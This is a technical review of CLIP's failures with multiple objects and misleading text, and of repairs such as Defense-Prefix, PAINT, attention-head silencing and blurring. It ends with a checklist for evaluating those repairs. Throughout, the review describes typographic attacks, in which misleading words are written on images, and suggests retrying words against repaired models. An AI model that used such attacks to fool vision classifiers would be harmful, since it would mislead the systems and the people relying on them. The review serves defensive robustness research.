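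An ideal model must satisfy a condition on ranking: a picture of a dog and a bicycle must be closer to the text for either object than to the text for anything absent. The first lemma turns this into an optimisation problem. For a picture of objects 1 and 2, it looks for the embedding *v* of length 1 that maximises

v · u_1 + v · u_2 − (v · u_3 + … + v · u_M)

where *u_k* is now the embedding of a picture of object *k* alone. If *S* is the sum of all *M* vectors, the same expression can be written as

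v · (2u_1 + 2u_2 − S)

Kang and colleagues assume *S* is about zero. The best *v* then points along *u_1 + u_2*, the weighted sum with equal weights.

This step is doubtful. Its justification is that random vectors in many dimensions are spread roughly symmetrically, but this makes their average small, not their sum. If the vectors were perpendicular unit vectors, the sum of 500 of them would have a length of about 22, compared with 2.8 for *2u_1 + 2u_2*, and the best *v* would point mostly away from the absent objects. The sum is exactly zero if the vectors form a regular simplex, in which every pair is equally far apart. The paper uses that arrangement later in its argument about negation, but real CLIP embeddings are not spread out so evenly.

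An embedding can also meet the condition without being optimal. For example, an embedding with cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 for the two objects, and 0 for everything else, ranks both above all absent objects. The lemma therefore identifies the best embedding under one objective but doesn't prove that every successful model must use an equal mixture. Even if every model did, both objects would still be detectable.

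A second lemma goes further and claims that CLIP can't represent which attribute belongs to which object. It assumes that making an object red adds the same vector whether the object is a car or a ball. A red car with a black ball then adds up to exactly the same embedding as a black car with a red ball:

car + red + ball + black = car + black + ball + red

The conclusion depends on that assumption. Kang and colleagues found that the two embeddings stayed nearly identical when random noise was added to the vectors, but random noise is different from a consistent change in what "red" adds to each object. Uselis and colleagues trained small models from scratch on scenes with several objects and found that, with enough varied examples, the models matched attributes to objects even in new combinations. In the successful models, attributes interacted multiplicatively, so the effect of "red" depended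 on the object. A single vector can therefore encode which attribute belongs to which object, at least in simple scenes.

Kang and colleagues also tested real photographs. For each image in COCO's validation set, they calculated the cosine similarity between CLIP's embedding of the image and its embedding of each annotated object's label. The average similarity fell as the number of objects grew. Beyond six to eight objects, it was about the same as the average between the labels and images of random noise.

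The fall in cosine similarity is consistent with the weighted-sum account, but it doesn't show that CLIP can no longer recognise the objects. On a photograph of a crowded table, "fork" can still score higher than "giraffe" even when both cosines are low. The relevant baseline is the cosine between the same photograph and labels for objects that aren't in it. Objects also tend to appear smaller in photographs that contain many of them, so the number of objects may not be the only cause of the fall.

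### One object out of three

COCO photographs have 2.9 category labels on average, but *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* reports that CLIP responded to only about one object in each. The study attributes this to training on captions, which leads CLIP to encode the most prominent object and treat the others as context.

The study converts CLIP's scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which probably exaggerates the effect because all the labels must share a total of 100%. Suppose CLIP's cosines are 0.28 for "motorcycle", 0.26 for "person" and 0.25 for "car", with every other label far behind. At CLIP's usual scale of 100, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. If a label counts as a response only above 50%, at most one label can count for each image, even if the embedding contains information about several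 objects.

The study's accuracy figures also leave the size of the problem uncertain. Zero-shot CLIP had a mean average precision of 36.9% on COCO, compared with 78.5% for a ResNet-101 trained on COCO's labels. But the initial predictions of the study's largest CLIP model scored 64.9% on the training photographs. The two CLIP results may differ because of the model or the scoring method.

Combining those initial predictions with predictions for random crops raised the figure from 64.9% to 70.6%. CLIP can therefore recognise in a crop some objects that it ranks too low in the whole photograph. The ten hardest categories for CLIP included spoons, handbags and toothbrushes, which are usually small and appear alongside other objects. Cropping enlarges such objects and removes their neighbours, so the improvement doesn't show whether the difficulty came from their size or their neighbours.

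### Why CLIP calls a lemon purple

CLIP can also make mistakes because it favours a text that accounts for more of the picture. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) placed photographs of two different fruits or vegetables side by side on a white background. They gave CLIP sentences such as "In this picture, the color of the lemon is purple" and had it choose among red, yellow, purple, green and orange.

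CLIP chose the right colour 92.9% of the time when the picture contained one object. With two objects, it chose the right colour 1.1% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing, and the other object's colour 93.2% of the time. For example, given a picture of a lemon and an aubergine, CLIP labelled the lemon purple and the aubergine yellow.

Yamada and colleagues call this concept association bias. The word "lemon" already implies yellow, so adding "yellow" to the sentence gives little more information about the picture, whereas adding "purple" partly describes the aubergine, which the sentence otherwise omits.

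The weighted-sum account can reproduce this behaviour. Give the lemon's shape, the aubergine's shape and each colour perpendicular unit vectors, and let the word "lemon" contribute both the shape and yellow. The picture and the two texts are then

picture = lemon shape + yellow + aubergine shape + purple

"yellow lemon" = lemon shape + yellow + yellow

"purple lemon" = lemon shape + yellow + purple

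The picture's cosine similarity is 0.67 with "yellow lemon" and 0.87 with "purple lemon", so the wrong text scores higher. For a picture of the lemon alone, "yellow lemon" scores higher, at 0.95 versus 0.82.

The same calculation predicts a tie when the colours are unnatural. If the lemon is red and the aubergine is green, the word "lemon" implies neither colour, and "red lemon" and "green lemon" both score 0.58. Yamada and colleagues tested this with generated pictures of unnaturally coloured fruit and vegetables. CLIP chose the right colour 43.6% of the time and the other object's colour 51.7% of the time, so it nearly always chose one of the two colours present, but its choice between them was close to chance.

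The bias persisted when the researchers placed the objects one above the other, arranged them diagonally or made one larger. It also appeared in ordinary photographs. Yamada and colleagues examined 100 of CLIP's mistakes on colour questions from a standard benchmark and attributed about half of them to the bias.

Other models differ widely on the original two-object pictures:

| Model and method | Right colour | Other object's colour |
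|---|---|---|
| CLIP, comparing vectors | 1.1% | 93.2% |
| BLIP, comparing vectors | 8.6% | 87.9% |
| BLIP, processing image and text together | 12.3% | 84.1% |
| BLIP, generating a caption | 43.8% | 47.1% |
| OFA, generating text | 85.5% | 7.8% |

BLIP's results depend on how it uses the image, which is evidence that the method of comparing image and text matters. But methods that process image and text together can use separate parts of the image, so their better results don't show how much information a single vector contains. OFA, which was trained only to generate text, also differs from CLIP in its design and training data.

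### Reading colours from the embedding

Classifiers trained directly on CLIP's image embeddings provide a better test of what the embeddings contain. In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) used pictures of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, and trained a linear probe for each shape to predict its colour. They tested the probes on pairs of coloured shapes that had not appeared together in training.

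With two objects in the picture, the probes for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 were 96% accurate, compared with 12% for guessing among eight colours. A list of the colours in the picture would not be enough for this, because someone who knew only that it contained red and blue would name the cube's colour correctly about half the time. As a control, the researchers trained an image encoder only to recognise which colours were present, and probes on its embeddings were 66% accurate.

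In another test, the researchers increased the number of objects from two to ten, and accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60%. Part of this drop comes from stricter scoring. There were only three shapes, so a picture of ten objects had to contain several of the same shape, and an answer counted as correct only if it gave every colour of that shape.

A visual search task gave similar results. The pictures contained green spheres and red cubes, and half of them also contained one red sphere. Since red objects and spheres were always present, a classifier had to detect both properties in the same object. With up to 35 objects, classifiers trained on CLIP's embeddings were right more than 80% of the time, while zero-shot CLIP did no better than guessing.

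These results contradict the second lemma in *Is CLIP ideal?* for real CLIP models. If swapping the colours of two objects left the embedding unchanged, no classifier could tell from it which colour belonged to which object. However, the same three researchers wrote both studies that contradict the lemma, and both rely mostly on simple computer-generated scenes.

Koishigarina and colleagues then looked for the fault in the comparison between image and text. CLIP had to choose between a correct caption, such as "yellow sphere and red cube", and one with the colours swapped. It was right 50% to 56% of the time on three datasets. The researchers trained a matrix *A* to transform the text vectors before the comparison, replacing the usual product of image vector *v* and text vector *t* with

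v · (A t)

A learned matrix raised accuracy on new combinations to between 94% and 97% without changing either encoder. The image embeddings must therefore have already contained the necessary information, in a form that the original text vectors didn't match. But the matrix was trained on the same kinds of scenes as the test, with swapped captions as negative examples, and it slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet.

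The embedding can therefore hold much of the information about the target even when CLIP gives the wrong label, and part of the failure comes from comparing the embedding with a text that names only one object. Some information is still lost. Chew and colleagues found a much weaker signal for a dog near the edge, and small objects were harder to identify in Abbasi and colleagues' scenes, whereas the colour probes mostly dealt with clearly visible objects of similar size. Identifying a cube's colour is also easier than telling two breeds of dog apart.

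### Giving two objects one name

Koishigarina and colleagues object to earlier tests that compared a picture of several objects with texts that each described only one. For a picture of a yellow sphere and a red cube, "yellow sphere" is true but leaves out the cube, while "yellow cube" is false but mentions a feature of each object. CLIP was trained to find the caption that best matches a whole picture, so its preference for "yellow cube" may result from the incomplete options rather than an inability to match colours to objects.

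The objection applies to the lemon experiment, but it can't explain all of CLIP's errors. In Koishigarina and colleagues' test, CLIP did little better than guessing even when both captions mentioned both objects. Mentioning both objects removes one source of error, but it doesn't make the image and text vectors match on which attribute belongs to which object.

Each candidate label in ImageNet classification names one class, so it leaves something out when an image shows several objects. For a dog beside a bicycle, "A photo of a dog." omits the bicycle and "A photo of a bicycle." omits the dog. If CLIP predicts "bicycle", top-1 accuracy doesn't show whether the model also failed to recognise the dog.

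A fairer score would also record how the target ranks against classes that are not in the picture. Suppose the target is "dog" and the cosines are 0.27 for "bicycle", 0.25 for "dog" and 0.22 for the best absent class. "Bicycle" ranks first, but CLIP still scores "dog" above every absent class. If the best absent class scores 0.26 instead, CLIP has a problem recognising the dog, and accepting "bicycle" as a second correct answer would not reveal it. Calculating this score would require a complete list of the objects in each photograph, and ImageNet's existing multi-label lists have gaps.

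Another check would be to show CLIP a photo of a dog and a bicycle and have it choose between "A photo of a dog and a bicycle." and "A photo of a cat and a bicycle." Both captions mention the distractor, so the choice depends mainly on whether the dog's contribution to the embedding still matches its name. The test would need to include both object orders for each caption, because Abbasi and colleagues found that the order can greatly change CLIP's choice.

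## Reducing the sensitivity and checking the repair

When an unrelated word or object changes CLIP's label, the image embedding often still contains much of the information about the target object, so a repair doesn't have to teach the model to recognise it again. A repair can change the prompt, the model's weights, some of its attention heads or the picture itself. All these repairs start from a trained model, so they take far less compute than training a new one on images without text.

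### A new token in the prompt

Defense-Prefix, a method from Azuma and Matsui, adds a new token to the prompt just before the class name. CLIP's text encoder first turns each token into a vector, and training adjusts only the new token's vector. A photograph of a dog with "mouse" written on it should then no longer match the prompt for "mouse", because the new token has changed that prompt's text vector.

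The training photographs came from ImageNet-100, and each had a copy with a wrong class name written on it. Training adjusted the token's vector to lower a combined penalty:

total penalty = defence penalty + 3 × identity penalty

The defence penalty is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability on the copy with text. The identity penalty is high when the token changes the class probabilities for the original photograph. Accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs fell from 62.0% to 55.8% without the identity penalty, but rose to 62.5% with it. With three tokens, average accuracy on ten clean datasets fell from 61.6% to 47.3%.

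Because the image encoder stays the same, anyone with stored image embeddings can keep them and recompute only the text embeddings. They can also leave out the token when the text in an image matters.

To test the method on real objects, Azuma and Matsui made RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photographs of objects in 100 categories. Each object has a tag with the name of another category. They chose the tag colour, pen colour and one of three lettering styles at random, and took the photographs from 10 centimetres to 2 metres away. Defense-Prefix raised the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 on these photographs from 47.2% to 58.0%, although it was trained only on digital text.

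### An average of two sets of weights

*Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (2022) introduced PAINT, which changes the model itself. It first fine-tunes a copy of the model on photographs with misleading text, then averages the copy's weights with the original ones:

new weight = (1 − α) × original weight + α × fine-tuned weight

If a weight is 0.20 in the original model and 0.40 in the fine-tuned copy, an α of 0.35 gives 0.27. An α of 0 gives the original model, and an α of 1 gives the fine-tuned copy, which may have lost some accuracy on other tasks. Values in between are a compromise between the two models.

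Patching ViT-L/14 on computer-generated text raised its accuracy on real photographs with misleading text by 41 percentage points, even though the patching data did not include the classes in those photographs. In the same paper, larger models were more susceptible to such text but easier to patch.

Azuma and Matsui compared PAINT with their own method on the smaller ViT-B/32, using an α of 0.35 and the same ImageNet-100 photographs for training:

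| Repair | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet with text | Ten datasets, clean | RTA-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 39.1% | 61.6% | 47.2% |
| Defense-Prefix | 62.5% | 49.8% | 60.9% | 58.0% |
| PAINT | 61.8% | 55.9% | 59.6% | 53.6% |

On ImageNet, PAINT recovered about 17 of the 23 points lost to the text and Defense-Prefix about 11, but Defense-Prefix did better on RTA-100. PAINT may have partly adapted to the style of the digital text, because the training and test images used the same procedure to add it, with the same three fonts and eight colours. Azuma and Matsui also conclude that their method, Defense-Prefix, copes better with changes in the appearance of text. However, they tested PAINT with only one model and one α, and PAINT can carry over to real photographs, where it gained 41 points with ViT-L/14.

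In the same comparison, Materzyńska and colleagues' learned projection scored 57.6% on RTA-100, about the same as Defense-Prefix, but lowered clean ImageNet accuracy by 7.6 points.

### Switching off attention heads

Dyslexify leaves the weights unchanged and switches off attention heads that Hufe and colleagues selected with a search that tries one head at a time. After switching off a head, the search compares accuracy on photographs that contain text to the accuracy just before that step. But it compares accuracy on clean images to that of the original model, so small losses from successive heads add up towards the limit of one percentage point.

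Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 80.0% on clean photographs and 50.0% on photographs with text. Switching off the first head changes these scores to 79.8% and 56.0%, so it stays off. Switching off the second as well gives 79.7% and 55.8%, so the search turns it back on. Switching off the third instead raises accuracy on photographs with text to 61.0%, but lowers clean accuracy to 78.9%, which is 1.1 points below the original, so the search stops and leaves only the first head off.

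The results for ImageNet-100 were:

| Image encoder | Clean, before | Clean, after | With text, before | With text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4% | 75.0% | 46.9% | 66.8% |
| ViT-L | 79.8% | 79.5% | 51.9% | 72.2% |
| ViT-H | 83.7% | 83.4% | 54.1% | 75.3% |
| ViT-G | 83.2% | 82.6% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1% | 84.7% | 61.9% | 78.6% |

Dyslexify raised accuracy on images with text by 16.7 to 22.1 points, and no model lost more than 0.7 points on clean photographs. Accuracy with text was still 6 to 14 points below clean accuracy, so Dyslexify removes most of the drop, but not all. The limit on clean losses applies only to the dataset used in the search. ViT-L lost 1.2 points on a food dataset and 1.7 on an aircraft dataset.

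The five models gained 12 to 17 points on RTA-100, which shows that the repair also works on real objects with tags. On ViT-L, Dyslexify scored higher than Defense-Prefix on RTA-100 (71.0% against 62.2%) but lower on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs of labelled objects (60.6% against 82.8%). Those photographs cover only about 20 kinds of object, so a few difficult ones can change the result considerably.

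Hufe and colleagues repeated the procedure on a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions. Misleading text lowered the model's accuracy at classifying lesions as benign or malignant from 77.8% to 55.2%, and switching off heads raised it to 70.9%. Switching off the heads also lowered accuracy on images without misleading text by 0.3 percentage points.

### Choosing the heads more precisely

The two 2026 papers that score heads by what they copy, as well as where they attend, silence the selected heads in the same way as Dyslexify. Liu and colleagues don't search through the heads one at a time, so they can select them in under a minute, even for the largest model. Hufe and colleagues' search took about an hour for ViT-B and more than six hours for ViT-L.

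Liu and colleagues improved ViT-H/14's accuracy on RTA-100 by silencing a few attention heads, but silencing more did not always help further. Accuracy rose from 53.4% to 66.5% with 4 heads silenced and to 76.3% with 15, but was 75.9% with 24. Clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell slightly, from 83.9% with 4 heads silenced to 83.2% with 24.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* tests two ways of selecting heads, the Clarity Score and text attribution with a learned dictionary. The next table combines the two papers' results, averaged over the same five OpenCLIP models. The photographs in the last column have text that an image-editing model added, for example as a neon sign or a billboard:

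| Repair | ImageNet-100, clean | RTA-100 | ImageNet-100 with edited-in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify, with a small sample of images | 81.3% | 67.0% | 72.8% |
| Text attribution, no dictionary | 81.0% | 71.7% | 77.0% |
| Text attribution, with dictionary | 81.1% | 70.8% | 76.7% |
| Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
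| Clarity Score, deciding per image | 81.4% | 67.7% | 74.8% |

All the newer methods do better than Dyslexify on images with text, but the margin on RTA-100 is at most about 5 points, and all except the version that decides per image lose slightly more accuracy on clean photographs. Part of the margin comes from the small sample, since Hufe and colleagues, whose search used far more images, report an average of 68.5% on RTA-100. The dictionary doesn't improve text attribution, so the version without it, which takes less computation, seems to be enough.

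The abstract of *Label-Free Localization* reports gains of up to 46.9%. This figure is in percentage points and comes from one model, ViT-H/14, whose accuracy on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs rose from 39.4% to 86.2%. On ImageNet-100 with text edited into the images, the same selection method gained between 12.8 and 23.3 points. Liu and colleagues report a starting accuracy of 46.1% for the unrepaired ViT-H/14 on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs, so the two papers seem to have scored this set differently, and the lower starting accuracy in *Label-Free Localization* leaves more room for a large gain.

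The abstract's figure of up to 1% for the loss in clean accuracy is an average over the five models. ViT-bigG/14 lost 3.3 points, from 85.4% to 82.1%, with heads chosen by the Clarity Score.

### Deciding for each image

A clean photograph gains nothing from having its text heads silenced, so *Label-Free Localization* also tests a version that decides for each image. It first measures the size of each selected head's contribution to the class token on clean photographs. For a new image, it calculates

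z = (size on this image − average size on clean images) / standard deviation on clean images

and silences the head only if *z* is above a threshold. Suppose a head's contribution has an average size of 2.0 on clean photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the threshold is 1. The head stays on for an image where the size is 2.2, because *z* is 0.4. It goes off for an image where the size is 2.8, because *z* is 1.6.

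This reduced the accuracy ViT-bigG/14 lost on clean images from 3.3 points to 0.4. Accuracy on images with edited-in text rose slightly, from 75.2% to 76.9%, but accuracy on RTA-100 fell from 74.7% to 70.6%. The researchers chose the threshold by testing seven values on photographs with misleading text and keeping the one that gave the highest accuracy, so this version needs some labelled examples even though the Clarity Score does not.

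Silencing heads helps much less in chat models that answer questions about pictures. When Liu and colleagues silenced heads in the image encoders of several recent models, accuracy on questions about images with misleading text rose by an average of 1.0 to 1.7 points for the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 models and hardly changed for InternVL3.5. One likely reason is that these models pass the vectors for all the patches to the language model. Hufe and colleagues warn that text can still affect the language model through these vectors when a repair protects only the class token.

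### Blurring the text

The simplest repair is to remove the text before CLIP receives the image. Hufe and colleagues tested this as a baseline, using software to detect text and then blurring it. On ImageNet-100 with text, blurring was more accurate than Dyslexify for all five models, by 1.7 to 10.8 points, and it changed clean accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Combining the two repairs was no better than blurring alone, except for a 0.02-point gain with ViT-H.

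Blurring requires running the text detector on every image, whereas Dyslexify's search runs once for each model. The test also used clear digital letters, which are easy to detect. The detector could miss handwriting, text on curved packaging or faint watermarks, and CLIP might still respond to them. Even so, given these results, a more complicated repair should have to outperform blurring.

### Cropping around the target

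Cropping can sometimes remove a bicycle from a photograph of a dog, which blurring can't do. In guided cropping, an object detector draws a box around something that could belong to one of the candidate classes, and CLIP classifies only the part of the photograph inside the box. Other systems detect every object first and classify each box separately.

Cropping an image to a box around the target removes distractors outside the box and enlarges the target. An object that covers 5% of the photograph takes up about 10 of the image encoder's 196 patches. If the crop has twice the area of the object, it takes up about 98 after cropping. Small targets should therefore benefit most, but a gain on them doesn't prove that distractors caused the original errors, because the larger size alone could explain it. To separate the two effects, researchers could enlarge the target by the same amount while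 keeping the distractor in view.

A crop can also fail because a rectangular box around one object can include another. This can explain why CLIP scored "cat" higher than "car" for the crop around a car with a cat on it, the example from *The devil is in the object boundary*. Nothing in the input indicated which object to name. A smaller box could exclude the cat only by cutting off part of the car. Painting over the cat would require its exact outline and could leave a cat-shaped patch, which might itself suggest a cat.

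If a photograph shows a dog and a bicycle, the detector may draw a good box around each and CLIP may label both correctly. ImageNet has only one label per image, so the system needs a rule for choosing between them. Choosing the box with the highest probability could bring back the original error, because the bicycle may be easier to recognise than the dog. Returning both labels avoids this problem, but the results are then no longer comparable with top-1 accuracy.

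Cropping doesn't help when the misleading text is on the target. Azuma and Matsui tested this with RegionCLIP, a detector that classifies parts of a picture using an image encoder derived from CLIP's. They wrote a wrong name inside the box around each object in COCO photographs and measured average precision, which rises with correct labels and falls with false detections. Even when they gave RegionCLIP the correct boxes, the text lowered its score from 65.5 to 25.0. Adding the Defense-Prefix token to the class names raised it to 41.0. When RegionCLIP had to find the boxes itself, the text lowered its score from 29.6 to 11.0, and the token raised it only to 14.4.

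### The cost of ignoring text

A model that ignores text is harder to mislead with a sticker, but it also loses useful information. Two cartons of the same shape may differ only in their printed words, and the sign may be the only part of a photograph that shows what a shop sells. ViT-B correctly identified a photographed word from a short list of options 55.5% of the time before Dyslexify and 25.0% afterwards. Hufe and colleagues advise against using their repaired models for tasks that benefit from reading.

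Average ImageNet accuracy could hide a large drop on a few classes that depend on reading. If 10 of the 1,000 classes depended on reading and a repair lowered accuracy on each by 30 points, average accuracy would fall by only 0.3 points. The small drops in accuracy on clean images in these studies therefore don't show that reading has little value for the classes that depend on it.

Deciding whether to apply the repair to each image doesn't solve this problem either. The selected heads respond to writing in general, so a useful product label is likely to trigger the repair just as a misleading sticker would. *Label-Free Localization* leaves the loss of reading ability to future work. Defense-Prefix is more flexible because users can compare the same image embedding with prompts with and without the token, but they still have to decide which comparison to trust.

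### Text repairs and distracting objects

None of the papers on Defense-Prefix, Dyslexify and the two 2026 methods tests its repair on images containing an unrelated object. Azuma and Matsui say they addressed only typographic attacks. There is little reason to expect the repairs to help much with unrelated objects, because the training pairs for Defense-Prefix differ only in their text, and the other methods select heads for their response to text.

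Silencing attention heads could have side effects, because some of the selected heads in ViT-B/16 may respond to anything near the edge of a picture. Silencing them might reduce the influence of a distracting bicycle at the edge, but it might also reduce the influence of a target there, such as a dog. Testing the original and repaired models on the same photographs, before and after the dog and the bicycle are swapped, would show whether the repair weakens targets too.

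### A checklist for judging a repair

- Measure clean accuracy on ImageNet with all 1,000 candidate labels, and check individual classes and other datasets as well as the average. Defense-Prefix lost only 0.6 points on average over ten datasets but 3.9 on one that consists of textures.

- Use words, fonts and positions that played no part in building the repair, and include real handwriting. Photographs like those in SCAM are especially useful because each has a copy with a blank note.

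- Choose the misleading words again for the repaired model. Hufe and colleagues argue that they can't optimise an attack against Dyslexify because adding text is not a differentiable operation. But an attacker can simply try many words and keep those that work, as Goh and colleagues did with the original CLIP.

- Insert unrelated objects as well as text, at several sizes and positions, and compare the results with a blank patch of the same area. For a repair that crops the picture, include objects that overlap the target's box.

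- Report separate results for classes and tasks that need reading, such as street signs, menus and packaging. Writing the correct class name on a photograph is another useful test, because it shows whether the model can still benefit from text that is right.
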